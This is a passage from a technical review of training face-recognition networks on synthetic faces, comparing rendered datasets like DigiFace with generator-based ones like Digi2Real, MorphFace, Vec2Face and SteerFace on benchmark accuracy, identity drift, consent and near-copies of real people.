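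It also cannot show which objective leads to less memorisation, because every test face looked straight ahead under the same light and the researchers did not measure how well the networks recognised people from new pictures. Agreement with the human judgments peaked before the final layers and then fell. Those layers may have specialised in the training people, but training to name synthetic people cannot be the only cause of the drop, since it also occurred in the network trained on codes and in one trained to recognise objects.

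### Cues that real people also carry

Most of these measures weaken cues that also help to recognise real people. A mole may be the easiest way to tell two similar faces apart, but if each mole appears on 20 synthetic people, the network learns to give moles little weight.

How much a cue should count depends on two probabilities. Let $r$ be the chance that it matches in two pictures of the same person, and $s$ the chance that it matches in pictures of two different people. In bits, the evidence that the pictures show one person is

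$$\log_2\frac{r}{s}\ \text{ if the cue matches},\qquad \log_2\frac{1-r}{1-s}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

In the example with 20 equally common hair styles, $s$ is about 0.05. If every synthetic person keeps one style, $r$ is 1, and a match gives 4.3 bits of evidence that two images show the same person. A mismatch is conclusive evidence against, because no synthetic person ever appears with two styles. If 70% of real pairs show the same style, a match between real images gives 3.8 bits, but a mismatch gives only 1.7 bits of evidence against. Fixed hair therefore exaggerates the evidence from a match only slightly, but it teaches the network to treat a change of style as proof that the images show different people.

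When 20 people share a texture, a matching texture is weaker evidence that two pictures show the same person, but two pictures with different textures still always show different people. To correct this, the designer has to let skin and hair change within one person's pictures about as often as they do in life. The identity label could then no longer depend on an exact texture and hair style, as it does in DigiFace, and the designer would need data on how often real people's skin and hair change.

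It is uncertain how much a network would lose if it relied less on skin. *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* tested people and a face-trained network on which of two altered faces looked more like a target. Both gave more weight to shape than to texture, which suggests the loss would be small for ordinary comparisons. But close relatives and other lookalikes have similarly shaped faces, so skin marks may matter much more for telling them apart.

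## How well networks trained on rendered faces recognise real people

Networks trained only on rendered faces have become much better at recognising real people since 2018, but they still make far more mistakes than networks trained on photographs. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the domain gap.

### The gap in 2018

Kortylewski and colleagues believed they were the first to measure the gap in face recognition between training on renders and training on photographs. They trained one FaceNet-type network on a million images of 10,000 invented people, rendered from the Basel Face Model, and another on the roughly 450,000 photographs in a cleaned version of CASIA-WebFace. They used the triplet loss and no augmentation for both. The network trained on renders scored 80.1% on LFW, and the one trained on photographs scored 94.1%. On IJB-A, at a false accept rate of 10%, their true accept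 rates were 62.5% and 86.8% respectively.

The two networks were much closer on Multi-PIE, where the one trained on renders scored 88.9% and the one trained on photographs scored 91.2%. This is good evidence that the first network had not just memorised its 10,000 invented people, since it could compare real strangers almost as well as the second. However, Multi-PIE suited the renders because it has a constant background and, like them, an even spread of head poses. Limiting the renders to nearly frontal poses lowered accuracy on Multi-PIE by about 14 points, so broad pose coverage was probably making up for other weaknesses.

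An earlier study found that systems for tracking objects in video worked practically as well after training on virtual scenes as on real ones. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that tracking relies on large features, which are easy to simulate, while faces differ in small details that their model could not reproduce. They also blame the model's lack of facial hair and its narrow range of people. In their 2019 paper, they add that the inside of the mouth is missing too.

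### Renders first, photographs second

A developer who has some photographs can train a network first on renders (pre-training) and then on the photographs (fine-tuning). Kortylewski and colleagues compared this with training on the same photographs alone.

| Photographs used | LFW, photographs alone | LFW, renders first | IJB-A, photographs alone | IJB-A, renders first | Multi-PIE, photographs alone | Multi-PIE, renders first |
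|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.1 | – | 62.5 | – | 88.9 |
| 10,000 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 40.7 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| 50,000 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 66.2 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| 100,000 | 89.1 | 93.6 | 71.3 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| 200,000 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 81.9 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| All (about 453,000) | 94.1 | 95.8 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 93.3 |

On LFW and IJB-A, networks trained only on a million renders did better than those trained on 10,000 photographs but worse than those trained on 50,000. Pre-training on the renders helped regardless of how many photographs were used afterwards, though the gain on LFW shrank from 7.7 points with 10,000 photographs to 1.7 with all of them. That smaller gain still removed more than a quarter of the errors made without pre-training.

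Kortylewski and colleagues later concluded that pre-training on renders can reduce the number of photographs needed by 75%. That is about right for LFW and Multi-PIE, where pre-training on renders and then training on 100,000 photographs matched the result from the full collection or came within half a point of it. On IJB-A, this approach was still 1.8 points behind.

The wide range of poses must have contributed to the benefit. Longer training alone does not explain it, because pre-training on a million nearly frontal renders had lowered accuracy on LFW and IJB-A.

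### DigiFace-1M

DigiFace narrowed the gap with more realistic heads, hair, accessories and strong augmentation. The table shows Bae and colleagues' main results. Those in the first two rows come from a 50-layer network and the rest from a 100-layer one.

| Training data | LFW | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB-30 | CALFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 SynFace pictures | 91.93 | 75.03 | 70.43 | 61.63 | 74.73 | 74.75 |
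| 500,000 DigiFace pictures | 95.40 | 87.40 | 78.87 | 76.97 | 78.62 | 83.45 |
| 1.22 million DigiFace pictures | 96.17 | 89.81 | 82.23 | 81.10 | 82.55 | 86.37 |
| The same, then 120,000 photographs | 99.33 | 95.93 | 89.47 | 91.55 | 91.78 | 93.61 |
| 5.8 million photographs, ArcFace | 99.81 | 98.40 | 92.72 | 98.05 | 95.96 | 96.99 |

Bae and colleagues say that they reduced SynFace's error rate by 52.5% on LFW and by 46.0% on average, but their network was larger than SynFace's and was trained on more than twice as many pictures. With the same network and number of pictures, the reductions are 43% and 34%.

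Even this comparison does not isolate the benefit of rendering, because Bae and colleagues also used a newer training loss and their own augmentation. In a separate test, that augmentation had raised average accuracy by 10.9 points. They argue that SynFace's generator can change a person's identity when it changes the pose, and that it does not keep the face consistent in 3D. The 12-point advantage on CFP-FP, which tests matching between frontal and profile views, fits that explanation.

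The DigiFace network trained without photographs made about 230 mistakes on the 6,000 LFW pairs, while ArcFace made about 11. Fine-tuning on 120,000 photographs, 2% of the number used for ArcFace, reduced the DigiFace network's mistakes to about 40.

Bae and colleagues call the fine-tuned network comparable to methods trained on millions of photographs. This is fair only for the weakest of the six methods they list, and only on LFW, CFP-FP and CPLFW, where the fine-tuned network averaged 94.91% and the weakest method averaged 94.69%. ArcFace averaged 96.98% on those three benchmarks. Over all five benchmarks, the fine-tuned network made more than twice as many errors as ArcFace.

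In a smaller experiment, Bae and colleagues took a 50-layer network trained on renders and fine-tuned it on 40,000 photographs, 20 each of 2,000 people. Its average accuracy rose from 85.32% to 92.67%. In a related test, networks trained on up to 40,000 photographs alone did worse than a network trained on renders alone, so using both worked much better than using either one.

Training on the renders and then fine-tuning on the photographs worked better than mixing the two from the start, perhaps because the renders far outnumbered the photographs. During fine-tuning, Bae and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a hundredth of its former value in the part of the network that computes embeddings, to preserve what the network had learned from the renders.

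These experiments were meant to simulate a developer collecting a small set of photographs with consent, but the 40,000 photographs came from CASIA-WebFace. Photographs of volunteers taken in a single session would show no ageing and less variation in hair, lighting and camera, so a real consented collection of the same size might help less.

### Why the age benchmarks lag

Without fine-tuning, the DigiFace network was 17 points behind ArcFace on AgeDB-30 and 13 points behind on CALFW, compared with 4 to 10 points on the other benchmarks. The gaps on AgeDB-30 and CALFW are larger partly because each DigiFace person appears at only one age.

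DigiFace's labelling makes the problem worse. Its skin textures come from people of various ages, but each synthetic person keeps one texture. Pictures with smooth skin and pictures with wrinkled skin therefore always show different people during training, and the network can learn to treat signs of age as evidence against a match. That hurts accuracy on AgeDB-30, where even matching photographs are decades apart. The tester can choose a lower threshold to compensate, but many errors remain because some people age more visibly than others.

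Ageing probably accounts for only part of the lag. The DigiFace network also averaged 7.6 points below ArcFace on the three benchmarks without large age gaps. If the causes of that difference lowered accuracy by about as much on the age benchmarks, they would explain about half of the 15-point average difference there.

### DigiFace beside newer datasets

In December 2025, Vidal and colleagues published a comparison of 14 synthetic datasets. They trained the same 101-layer network with the ArcFace loss on most of them, and copied the results for four from the original papers. DigiFace ranked tenth, averaging 79.40% over the five usual benchmarks, compared with 94.74% for CASIA-WebFace.

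This is 7 points below the best average that Bae and colleagues reported. Vidal and colleagues used different augmentation and made 20 passes through the data instead of 40, which may explain much of the difference. They also tested on IJB-B, IJB-C and TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces.

| Benchmark | SynFace | DigiFace | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 81.36 | 94.38 | 99.25 |
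| CFP-FP | 65.85 | 80.97 | 97.07 |
| CPLFW | 61.78 | 74.38 | 89.65 |
| AgeDB-30 | 60.66 | 71.20 | 94.40 |
| CALFW | 64.10 | 76.06 | 93.33 |
| IJB-B, true accept rate | 0.19 | 35.92 | 82.55 |
| IJB-C, true accept rate | 0.18 | 41.17 | 86.66 |
| TinyFace, correct person ranked first | 45.54 | 55.31 | 57.59 |

The IJB results are the most worrying for practical use. With the threshold set to accept only 0.01% of pairs of different people, the DigiFace network rejected almost two thirds of the pairs of the same person in IJB-B, while the CASIA-WebFace network rejected 17%.

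On TinyFace, DigiFace came within 2.3 points of CASIA-WebFace and ranked third of the ten synthetic datasets tested. TinyFace measures only whether the right person ranks first in a search, without setting a similarity threshold, and that may explain more of the result than low resolution hiding the skin. SynFace also did fairly well on TinyFace, even though it failed almost completely on IJB-B.

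*Beyond Real Faces* reports a similar result, using published scores for 21 synthetic datasets with training sets of around half a million pictures. DigiFace ranks 14th by average score, tenth on CFP-FP and 16th on AgeDB-30.

Researchers have also made far fewer datasets by rendering than by generation. Only two of the 25 synthetic datasets in that review, DigiFace and the million Basel renders, come purely from 3D models. The review cites a cost of $7,200 per 100,000 pictures for an earlier dataset made with the pipeline that DigiFace extends. The rankings compare one rendered dataset with many newer generated ones, so they do not show how good a new rendered dataset could be.

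No study from 2026 appears to have improved on DigiFace using only rendered data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the best synthetic training sets now match real ones, but all their examples were made with a generative network, either alone or combined with a 3D model.

### What could cause the gap

The gap has at least four possible causes: the renders look artificial, they leave out ways in which real faces vary, they cover too narrow a range of people, and the network memorises cues that identify the people in its training set. These causes overlap. For example, a skin texture that never ages leaves out a way in which real faces vary, and it is also a constant cue that the network can memorise.

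The large gain from augmentation suggests that the clean look of the renders lowers accuracy considerably. Rahimi, Razeghi and Marcel (2024), in *Synthetic to Authentic*, tested realism more directly by making existing DigiFace images look more like photographs. They used image translation and face restoration methods that need no identity labels. The images kept their original labels, and the methods were meant to leave each person recognisable. Networks trained on the altered images were more accurate on benchmarks of real faces than networks trained on the originals, so the artificial look of the renders accounts for at least some of the gap.

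The improvement does not show how much of the gap better realism could close, because the altered pictures may still have looked somewhat artificial. Rahimi and colleagues also chose not to use a recognition network to keep each person's identity fixed, so changes to some faces may have reduced the benefit.

The age benchmarks give the clearest evidence of how variation missing from the rendered faces affects recognition. No benchmark isolates the effect of the other omissions, such as jewellery, tattoos and changes of hair style.

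**Too narrow a range of people.** DigiFace's head shapes come from 511 scans, and photograph-trained networks do find its people unusually alike. In *Beyond Real Faces*, the average cosine similarity between pictures of different DigiFace people was 0.100, the third highest of 16 synthetic datasets. For most of the others it was below 0.04. If $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings, then for a large dataset

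$$\text{average similarity between different people}\approx\|\mu\|^2,\qquad \|\mu\|\approx\sqrt{0.100}\approx 0.32 .$$

Because each embedding has length one, the average similarity between DigiFace pictures implies that their embeddings share a sizeable common component. This component could come from similar heads or from the artificial look that all the renders share. The average similarity is only 0.024 in Digi2Real, the more realistic version of DigiFace, which suggests that the artificial look is responsible. However, the generative network may also have made the faces themselves more different.

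*On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* found the same tendency in 2026. It set thresholds for three networks so that 0.1% of LFW image pairs showing different people would match. At those thresholds, between 2.55% and 9.06% of such pairs in DigiFace matched. The sample had only 250 people and may not represent the whole dataset. This result, too, could arise because the synthetic people resemble each other or because their images share a look.

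The low true accept rates on IJB-B and IJB-C are consistent with memorisation. Dai and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs was much worse at separating lookalikes it had not seen in training, and lookalikes matter most at strict thresholds. However, a network trained on too narrow a range of people would also struggle to separate lookalikes. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the network on rendered people held out from training, as well as on real faces.

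### What fine-tuning can tell us

Fine-tuning on photographs cannot show how much each of the four causes matters, because it addresses all of them at once. The photographs capture real skin with real cameras, include some ageing and add new people, and training on them discourages the network from relying on cues that fail on real faces. The size and pattern of the gains still give some clues about which causes matter.

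In the 2018 experiment, fine-tuning the Basel network on 10,000 photographs raised its accuracy on LFW by only 2.6 points, while fine-tuning on 50,000 raised it by 11.7. This suggests that the network needed more than a simple adjustment to the look of photographs, since a small number of photographs should be enough to correct a uniform difference, such as a lack of noise in the renders. But a set of 10,000 photographs must contain either few people or few pictures of each, which makes it poor training data for any purpose.

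For missing variation, it helps to calculate how much of the gap to ArcFace the 120,000 photographs closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{A_{\text{fine-tuned}}-A_{\text{renders}}}{A_{\text{ArcFace}}-A_{\text{renders}}} .$$

The share was 87% on LFW, 71% on CFP-FP, 69% on CPLFW, 69% on CALFW and 62% on AgeDB-30. The photographs seem to have corrected problems that affect all kinds of comparison, and they may have included too few large age gaps to correct the rest. If they had mainly taught the network about ageing, the share should have been highest on the two age benchmarks, CALFW and AgeDB-30.

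Too narrow a range of scanned people could also explain the results. Even the smaller fine-tuning set has 2,000 people, about four times as many as were scanned for DigiFace. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning on the same number of photographs from a narrower and a broader population.

Networks trained on renders and then fine-tuned on real photographs did much better than networks trained on the same photographs alone, so they must have learned something from rendered people that also applies to real ones. This rules out the possibility that they learned only to recognise the people in their training renders. It does not show how much they also memorised identity-specific cues, because fine-tuning could have weakened those cues before the final test. Measuring accuracy on the training people and on held-out rendered people, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether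 it did.

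## Combining 3D models with generative networks, and what is lost in control and consent

Researchers have combined 3D models with generative networks in two ways to get both the exact labels of rendered faces and the realism of generated ones. Some render a face and then use a generative network to make it look like a photograph. Others generate the whole face with the network and use a morphable model to control its pose, lighting or expression. Both have produced more accurate recognition networks than training on renders alone, but both rely on photographs of people who never agreed to take part.

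### Making renders look like photographs

Gecer, Bhattarai and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Learning to Generate Photorealistic Face Images of New Identities*, created GANFaces, a dataset of 500,000 realistic pictures of 10,000 invented people. They sampled faces at random from a morphable model and rendered them with varied poses, lighting and expressions. A generator network then redrew each render, and a second network, the discriminator, compared the results with the photographs in CASIA-WebFace. Training pushed the generator towards pictures that the discriminator could not tell from photographs.

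A generator trained only against a discriminator can turn a render into a realistic photograph of a different person, so Gecer and colleagues added three constraints. First, another network had to reconstruct the original render from the realistic picture. Second, they trained that network on about 5,000 photographs paired with matching renders. Third, a face recognition network computed embeddings of the realistic pictures, and the loss pulled embeddings of the same synthetic person together and pushed those of different people apart.

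These constraints greatly affected recognition accuracy. With half of the VGG Face photographs as training data, adding GANFaces raised the true accept rate on IJB-A from 49.8% to 53.5%, at a false accept rate of 1%. Without the recognition network's constraint the rate was only 50.5%, and without the paired photographs it was 48.0%, lower than with no synthetic faces. The gain shrank with more real data. With all 1.8 million photographs, adding GANFaces raised accuracy on LFW from 94.8% to 94.9%. Gecer and colleagues always trained on GANFaces together with photographs, so their results do not show how well GANFaces would work alone.

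George and Marcel (2024), in *Digi2Real*, applied the same idea to DigiFace with a much more powerful generator. Instead of editing the render, they reduced it to an embedding and drew a new face from that. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. An ArcFace network computes embeddings of a DigiFace person's pictures, and their average, scaled to length one, becomes the person's prototype $\mu$.
2. For each of five pictures, the program picks a random point between the prototype and that picture's embedding $e$.
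3. An encoder translates the point into the internal description that Arc2Face uses. Arc2Face is a diffusion model, a generative network that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains.
4. The program adds a fixed correction to the description, equal to the average difference between real photographs and DigiFace renders.
5. Arc2Face draws several faces from the corrected description, and a face detector crops and aligns them.

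The second step moves along the surface of the sphere on which the embeddings lie:

$$v(\lambda)=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,e .$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $\mu$ and $e$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the result is the prototype, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the picture's own embedding. George and Marcel introduced this step because faces drawn directly from the individual embeddings drifted from the original person's identity, especially for extreme poses and expressions. If the embedding of a profile view lies 60 degrees from the prototype, the halfway point lies 30 degrees away. The resulting pictures show the same person more consistently, but they also vary less.

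The final dataset has 20,000 people with 20 pictures each. In George and Marcel's tests, training on it gave an average accuracy of 88.1% on the five usual benchmarks, compared with 78.2% for DigiFace and 81.1% for the DigiFace pictures that Rahimi and colleagues had altered. However, 78.2% is low for DigiFace. Bae and colleagues had obtained 83.45% with 500,000 DigiFace pictures and strong augmentation, and the gain over that result is less than five points.

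The improvement over that stronger baseline is uneven. Accuracy rose by about eight points on each of the two age benchmarks but by only 0.09 points on the pose benchmark CFP-FP. Arc2Face was trained on photographs of people of many ages, so it may have added some of the age variation that DigiFace lacks. Pulling every picture towards the prototype may have removed some of the pose variation that the renderer supplied.

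George and Marcel also found a weakness in DigiFace. When they increased the number of people from 10,000 to 80,000, average accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, but the true accept rate on IJB-B fell from 68.9% to 31.0%. In the pictures, they found people with similar head shapes who differed mainly in skin tone or accessories. Choosing the 20,000 people least similar to others raised the IJB-B rate from 57.2% to 70.1%. Lookalikes are unlikely to explain the whole problem. In another test, they kept the number of people the same and increased the pictures of each from 20 to 25, which cut the IJB-B rate from 67.9% to 30.8%, so this measure seems unstable.

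### Steering a generator with a morphable model

The second approach goes back to DiscoFaceGAN (2020), the generator that Qiu and colleagues used for SynFace. It produces realistic faces and has separate controls for identity, expression, pose and lighting. During training, a morphable model supplies examples of what each control should change, and the loss penalises the generator when changing one control also alters what the others govern. No renderer enforces this separation, so the generator may not always follow it.

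MorphFace, introduced by Mi and colleagues in 2025, uses renderings of a 3D morphable model to guide a diffusion model. It separates the identity of a face from its "style". For each training photograph, a recognition network called ElasticFace computes an embedding that represents the person's identity. For style, DECA, a network that fits a morphable model to a photograph, estimates 236 numbers: 100 for shape, 50 for expression, 9 for pose and camera, 50 for texture and 27 for lighting. MorphFace uses these numbers to render three images, which show the direction of the surface at each point, the unlit skin colour and the lit face. The diffusion model learns to reconstruct the photograph from noise, guided by the embedding and the three images.

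Another generative network generates a reference face for each new person. Mi and colleagues reject faces that are of poor quality or have a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more to another reference. ElasticFace computes the reference's embedding, which stays the same for all 50 pictures of that person. The program samples new style numbers for each picture from a distribution estimated from CASIA-WebFace, keeps the average face shape close to the reference, and renders the three guide images.

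The two guides can conflict, for instance when the embedding carries traces of a frontal view and the rendering shows a profile. Mi and colleagues observed that a diffusion model settles pose and lighting early and facial detail late, so they strengthen the style guide in the early steps and the identity guide in the later ones. The network predicts the noise twice, once with both guides and once without the guide to be strengthened, and combines the predictions:

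$$\epsilon_{\text{combined}}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{both}}-w\,\epsilon_{\text{one missing}} .$$

With $w=0.5$, this increases the missing guide's contribution by half. It raised average accuracy from 93.11% to 93.32% and the average similarity between pictures of the same person from 0.37 to 0.45.

MorphFace's accuracy is almost ten points higher than DigiFace's 83.45%, but renderings of the morphable model account for only 1.7 of those points. When Mi and colleagues removed the renderings and guided the generator by the embedding alone, accuracy was still 91.59%. Most of the remaining gain comes from a realistic generator trained on half a million photographs. The comparison with DigiFace is rough because the two teams used different augmentation.

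### Generators that need no 3D model

Vec2Face, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates faces from embeddings without a morphable model. It learns by reconstructing photographs from their embeddings, using a million photographs of 50,000 people. To invent a person, the program draws a random embedding and keeps it if its cosine similarity to every earlier one is at most 0.3. This rule rejected only 1.7% of 300,000 candidates, because random embeddings in 512 dimensions are usually far apart. To make different pictures of the person, the program adds a little random noise to the embedding. A separate procedure adjusts the embedding step by step until the generated head has the desired pose.

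*SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced a remaining fault in such generators to the embeddings that guide them. An embedding mostly describes the person, but it also contains some information about the photograph's lighting, expression and colour. This information helps the generator reconstruct the photograph during training, so the generator learns to treat it as part of the person, which the paper calls a shortcut. The paper found that whole datasets were skewed towards particular looks, such as a large share of smiling faces in DCFace and unrealistic colour tones in MorphFace.

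Their remedy is to rotate the embedding $c$ in a random direction each time the generator sees a photograph:

$$\hat c=\cos\theta\;c+\sin\theta\;c^{\perp},$$

where $c^{\perp}$ is a random vector of length one at right angles to $c$. The part along $c$ still identifies the person, while the random part drowns out the traces of the particular photograph. With angles drawn evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, average accuracy rose from 91.84% to 93.21%, and learning how far to rotate each embedding raised it to 93.72%.

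This fault also matters for identity memorisation. If a generator ties warm light to one person's embedding, that person may appear in warm light in most pictures, and a recognition network can identify them by the light. A renderer avoids this by sampling the lighting independently of identity. Mi and colleagues studied the shortcut in the generator but did not test whether recognition networks learn it from the pictures.

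| Training data | Pictures | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiFace | 500,000 | 95.40 | 87.40 | 76.97 | 83.45 |
| Digi2Real | 400,000 | 98.58 | 87.49 | 84.72 | 88.13 |
| Vec2Face | 500,000 | 98.87 | 88.97 | 93.12 | 92.00 |
| MorphFace | 500,000 | 99.25 | 94.11 | 91.80 | 93.32 |
| SteerFace | 500,000 | 99.40 | 94.67 | 92.73 | 93.72 |
| CASIA-WebFace (photographs) | 490,000 | 99.38 | 96.91 | 94.50 | 94.79 |

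The teams trained their recognition networks in different ways, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Wu and colleagues found that Vec2Face gave higher true accept rates than CASIA-WebFace on the stricter tests, with 83.8% against 78.7% on IJB-B and 87.0% against 83.4% on IJB-C.

### Generated faces as test data

In July 2026 Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined whether synthetic faces could replace photographs in benchmarks. They studied how to evaluate trained networks, not how to train them. They ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic datasets, with 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs from each, and compared the results with those on seven real benchmarks. A useful synthetic benchmark should rank the networks in the same order as the real benchmarks do.

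MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed most closely with the real benchmarks. Averaged over four error measures, their rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Digi2Real reached 0.73. ControlFace10k, one of the two datasets designed for evaluation, scored −0.52, so networks that did better on the real benchmarks tended to rank lower on it. Agreement was generally weaker on the measure that allows no false matches, which depends on the most similar pair of strangers.

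Two of the 24 networks had been trained on Vec2Face data, so some of the Vec2Face test pairs may have included identities from their training data. A good benchmark is not always good training data. SynFace, for example, ranked networks more accurately than its poor training results would suggest.

The study also compared each dataset's overall look with photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of image features are. Against five of the real benchmarks, Digi2Real scored 93 to 137 and MorphFace 32 to 64, so Digi2Real evidently still looks quite different from photographs. The comparison does not show how much closer Digi2Real came to photographs than DigiFace, because DigiFace was not among the 12 datasets.

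### When the label no longer matches the face

Unlike a renderer, a generative network does not work from a fixed 3D head, so a person's face can gradually become someone else's, a problem researchers call identity drift. The label then records the person the designer meant to show, who may not be the person in the picture. Mi and colleagues noticed that some people in DCFace appeared to change gender between pictures. According to *Beyond Real Faces*, identity mixup made SynFace's pictures of one person so different that a human reviewer would probably not group them together.

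In Vec2Face, the amount of noise controls how much a person's pictures vary. Average accuracy was 82.71% with only weak noise, and rose to 86.25% after adding moderate noise and 88.04% after adding stronger noise. When Wu and colleagues increased the strongest noise further, accuracy fell to 85.75%, probably because some pictures no longer looked like the labelled person. They note that identity in their generator is continuous, and that a chosen threshold separates one person from the next.

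Some loss of consistency can be worthwhile. In the SteerFace experiments, the average similarity between pictures of one person fell from 0.46 to 0.39 while accuracy rose by almost two points. Under the strongest rotation, similarity fell to 0.24, which Mi and colleagues considered too low for effective training. Similarity is an imperfect measure of drift, because changes in pose or lighting also lower it even if the person is the same.

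The measurement is also partly circular, because one recognition network supplies the embedding that defines each synthetic person and another checks whether the pictures match it. If both networks perform poorly on the same faces, such as children's, neither the generator nor the check will correct the error. With a renderer, the definition of a person does not depend on any recognition network.

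Digi2Real gives up most of DigiFace's other controls. The generator receives only an embedding of the render, so the new picture may not keep the original hairstyle, glasses, lighting or skin texture. The pipeline also loses the exact positions of the eyes and mouth, so it needs a face detector. A designer could share textures and hairstyles between rendered people to prevent memorisation, but could not be sure that the converted pictures would still share them.

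### Whose photographs the generators need

Apart from DigiFace, with its consented scans, all the training sets compared here depend on photographs at several points.

| Dataset | Source of the synthetic people | Photographs used to train the generator | Recognition network used in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiFace | 511 consented scans | No generator | None |
| GANFaces | Random codes from a morphable model | CASIA-WebFace and about 5,000 others | Trained on VGG Face |
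| Digi2Real | DigiFace | WebFace42M, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ | Trained on WebFace |
| MorphFace | Faces from another generator | CASIA-WebFace | ElasticFace, trained on photographs |
| Vec2Face | Random embeddings | One million pictures from WebFace4M | Trained on Glint360K |
| SteerFace | Faces from another generator | CASIA-WebFace | ElasticFace, trained on photographs |

Redrawing rendered faces with a generative network can remove the advantage of using consented scans. Digi2Real starts with DigiFace's synthetic faces and redraws them with a generator trained on the web photographs in WebFace42M. George and Marcel acknowledge this dependence and call for ways to add realism with as little real data as possible. The restoration network that Rahimi and colleagues used was also trained on photographs.

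Mi and colleagues give CASIA-WebFace as an example of legally compliant training data, which is hard to accept because its photographs were taken from the web. A developer who may lawfully train a generator on CASIA-WebFace could presumably train a recognition network on it directly, and the table of results suggests that this network would be more accurate than one trained on the generator's images.

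Such a developer can still share generated pictures with other researchers without sharing the original photographs, or use them to supplement those photographs, though neither use makes up for missing consent. When Wu and colleagues added 500,000 Vec2Face pictures to CASIA-WebFace, average accuracy rose from 94.79% to 95.50%.

### Near-copies of real people

Sharing generated pictures protects the people in the original photographs only if the generator does not reproduce their faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched six generated datasets for such copies: DCFace, IDNet, SFace, GANDiffFace and two versions of IDiff-Face. They used a recognition network to compare every synthetic picture with every photograph in the generator's training set. GANDiffFace uses two generators, and they checked only the photographs used to train the first. They then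 inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs in each dataset by eye.

All six datasets contained near-copies of real people. Some closely reproduced a particular photograph, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light, so the generators had learned more than individual images. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reported only examples on which several observers all agreed. They excluded pictures without a face, unconvincing matches, and children, whose faces are hard for networks and people to tell apart. DCFace's creators had already removed samples that were too similar to training photographs, but some near-copies remained.

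The study does not establish how common such copies are. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that almost every synthetic picture had a training photograph that the recognition network would accept as the same person, at a threshold with a false accept rate of 0.01%. They caution against treating this as proof of copying, and a simple calculation supports them. A generator trained on CASIA-WebFace has about 490,000 training photographs, so even a picture of a complete stranger would match about

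$$490{,}000\times 0.0001=49$$

of them by chance, if the error rate from the benchmark carried over. The visual comparisons are therefore much stronger evidence than the similarity scores.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not test Digi2Real, MorphFace or Vec2Face. Wu and colleagues checked Vec2Face themselves by comparing its 300,000 synthetic people with the 50,000 real people used to train the generator. They found that 1,194 synthetic people (0.398%) had a similarity above 0.4 to someone in the training set. Replacing these synthetic people made almost no difference to accuracy.

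A similarity above 0.4 does not prove that the generator copied anyone. Wu and colleagues found that about 17,000 of the 200,000 people in a real dataset had a match above 0.4 within that dataset. They attribute such matches to twins, close relatives and people who appear under two names. However, their check covered only the people in the generator's training data, not those whose photographs trained the recognition network or those whose embeddings determined how Vec2Face samples random people.

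The evidence that MorphFace does not copy real people is weaker. Mi and colleagues compared one picture of each synthetic person with one picture of each person in CASIA-WebFace and found an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.45 between pictures of the same synthetic person. They also show some of the closest matches, which look like different people. But a low average and a few examples cannot rule out rare copies among 500,000 pictures.

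A recognition network trained on synthetic faces may reveal which real photographs were used to train the face generator. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tried to identify each generator's training dataset by finding the real dataset whose people the recognition network distinguished best. They succeeded for six of eleven networks, whereas picking one of the seven real datasets at random would have succeeded about twice. But every generator had used CASIA-WebFace, FFHQ or both, and the other five datasets were benchmarks. An attacker who knew this and guessed between the two at random would also expect six successes. The attack failed for Digi2Real, and it identifies a dataset, not a person in it.

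DigiFace's skin textures also contain traces of real people, but those people agreed to be scanned. The people in a generator's training photographs were not given that choice, and removing every near-copy would not change that.

A generator trained only on consented photographs would avoid this, but it might lose much of its advantage. When Mi and colleagues trained the SteerFace generator on 52,000 photographs from FFHQ instead of the 490,000 in CASIA-WebFace, average accuracy was 84.54%, about one point above DigiFace. That generator still took its embeddings from a recognition network trained on photographs from the web.
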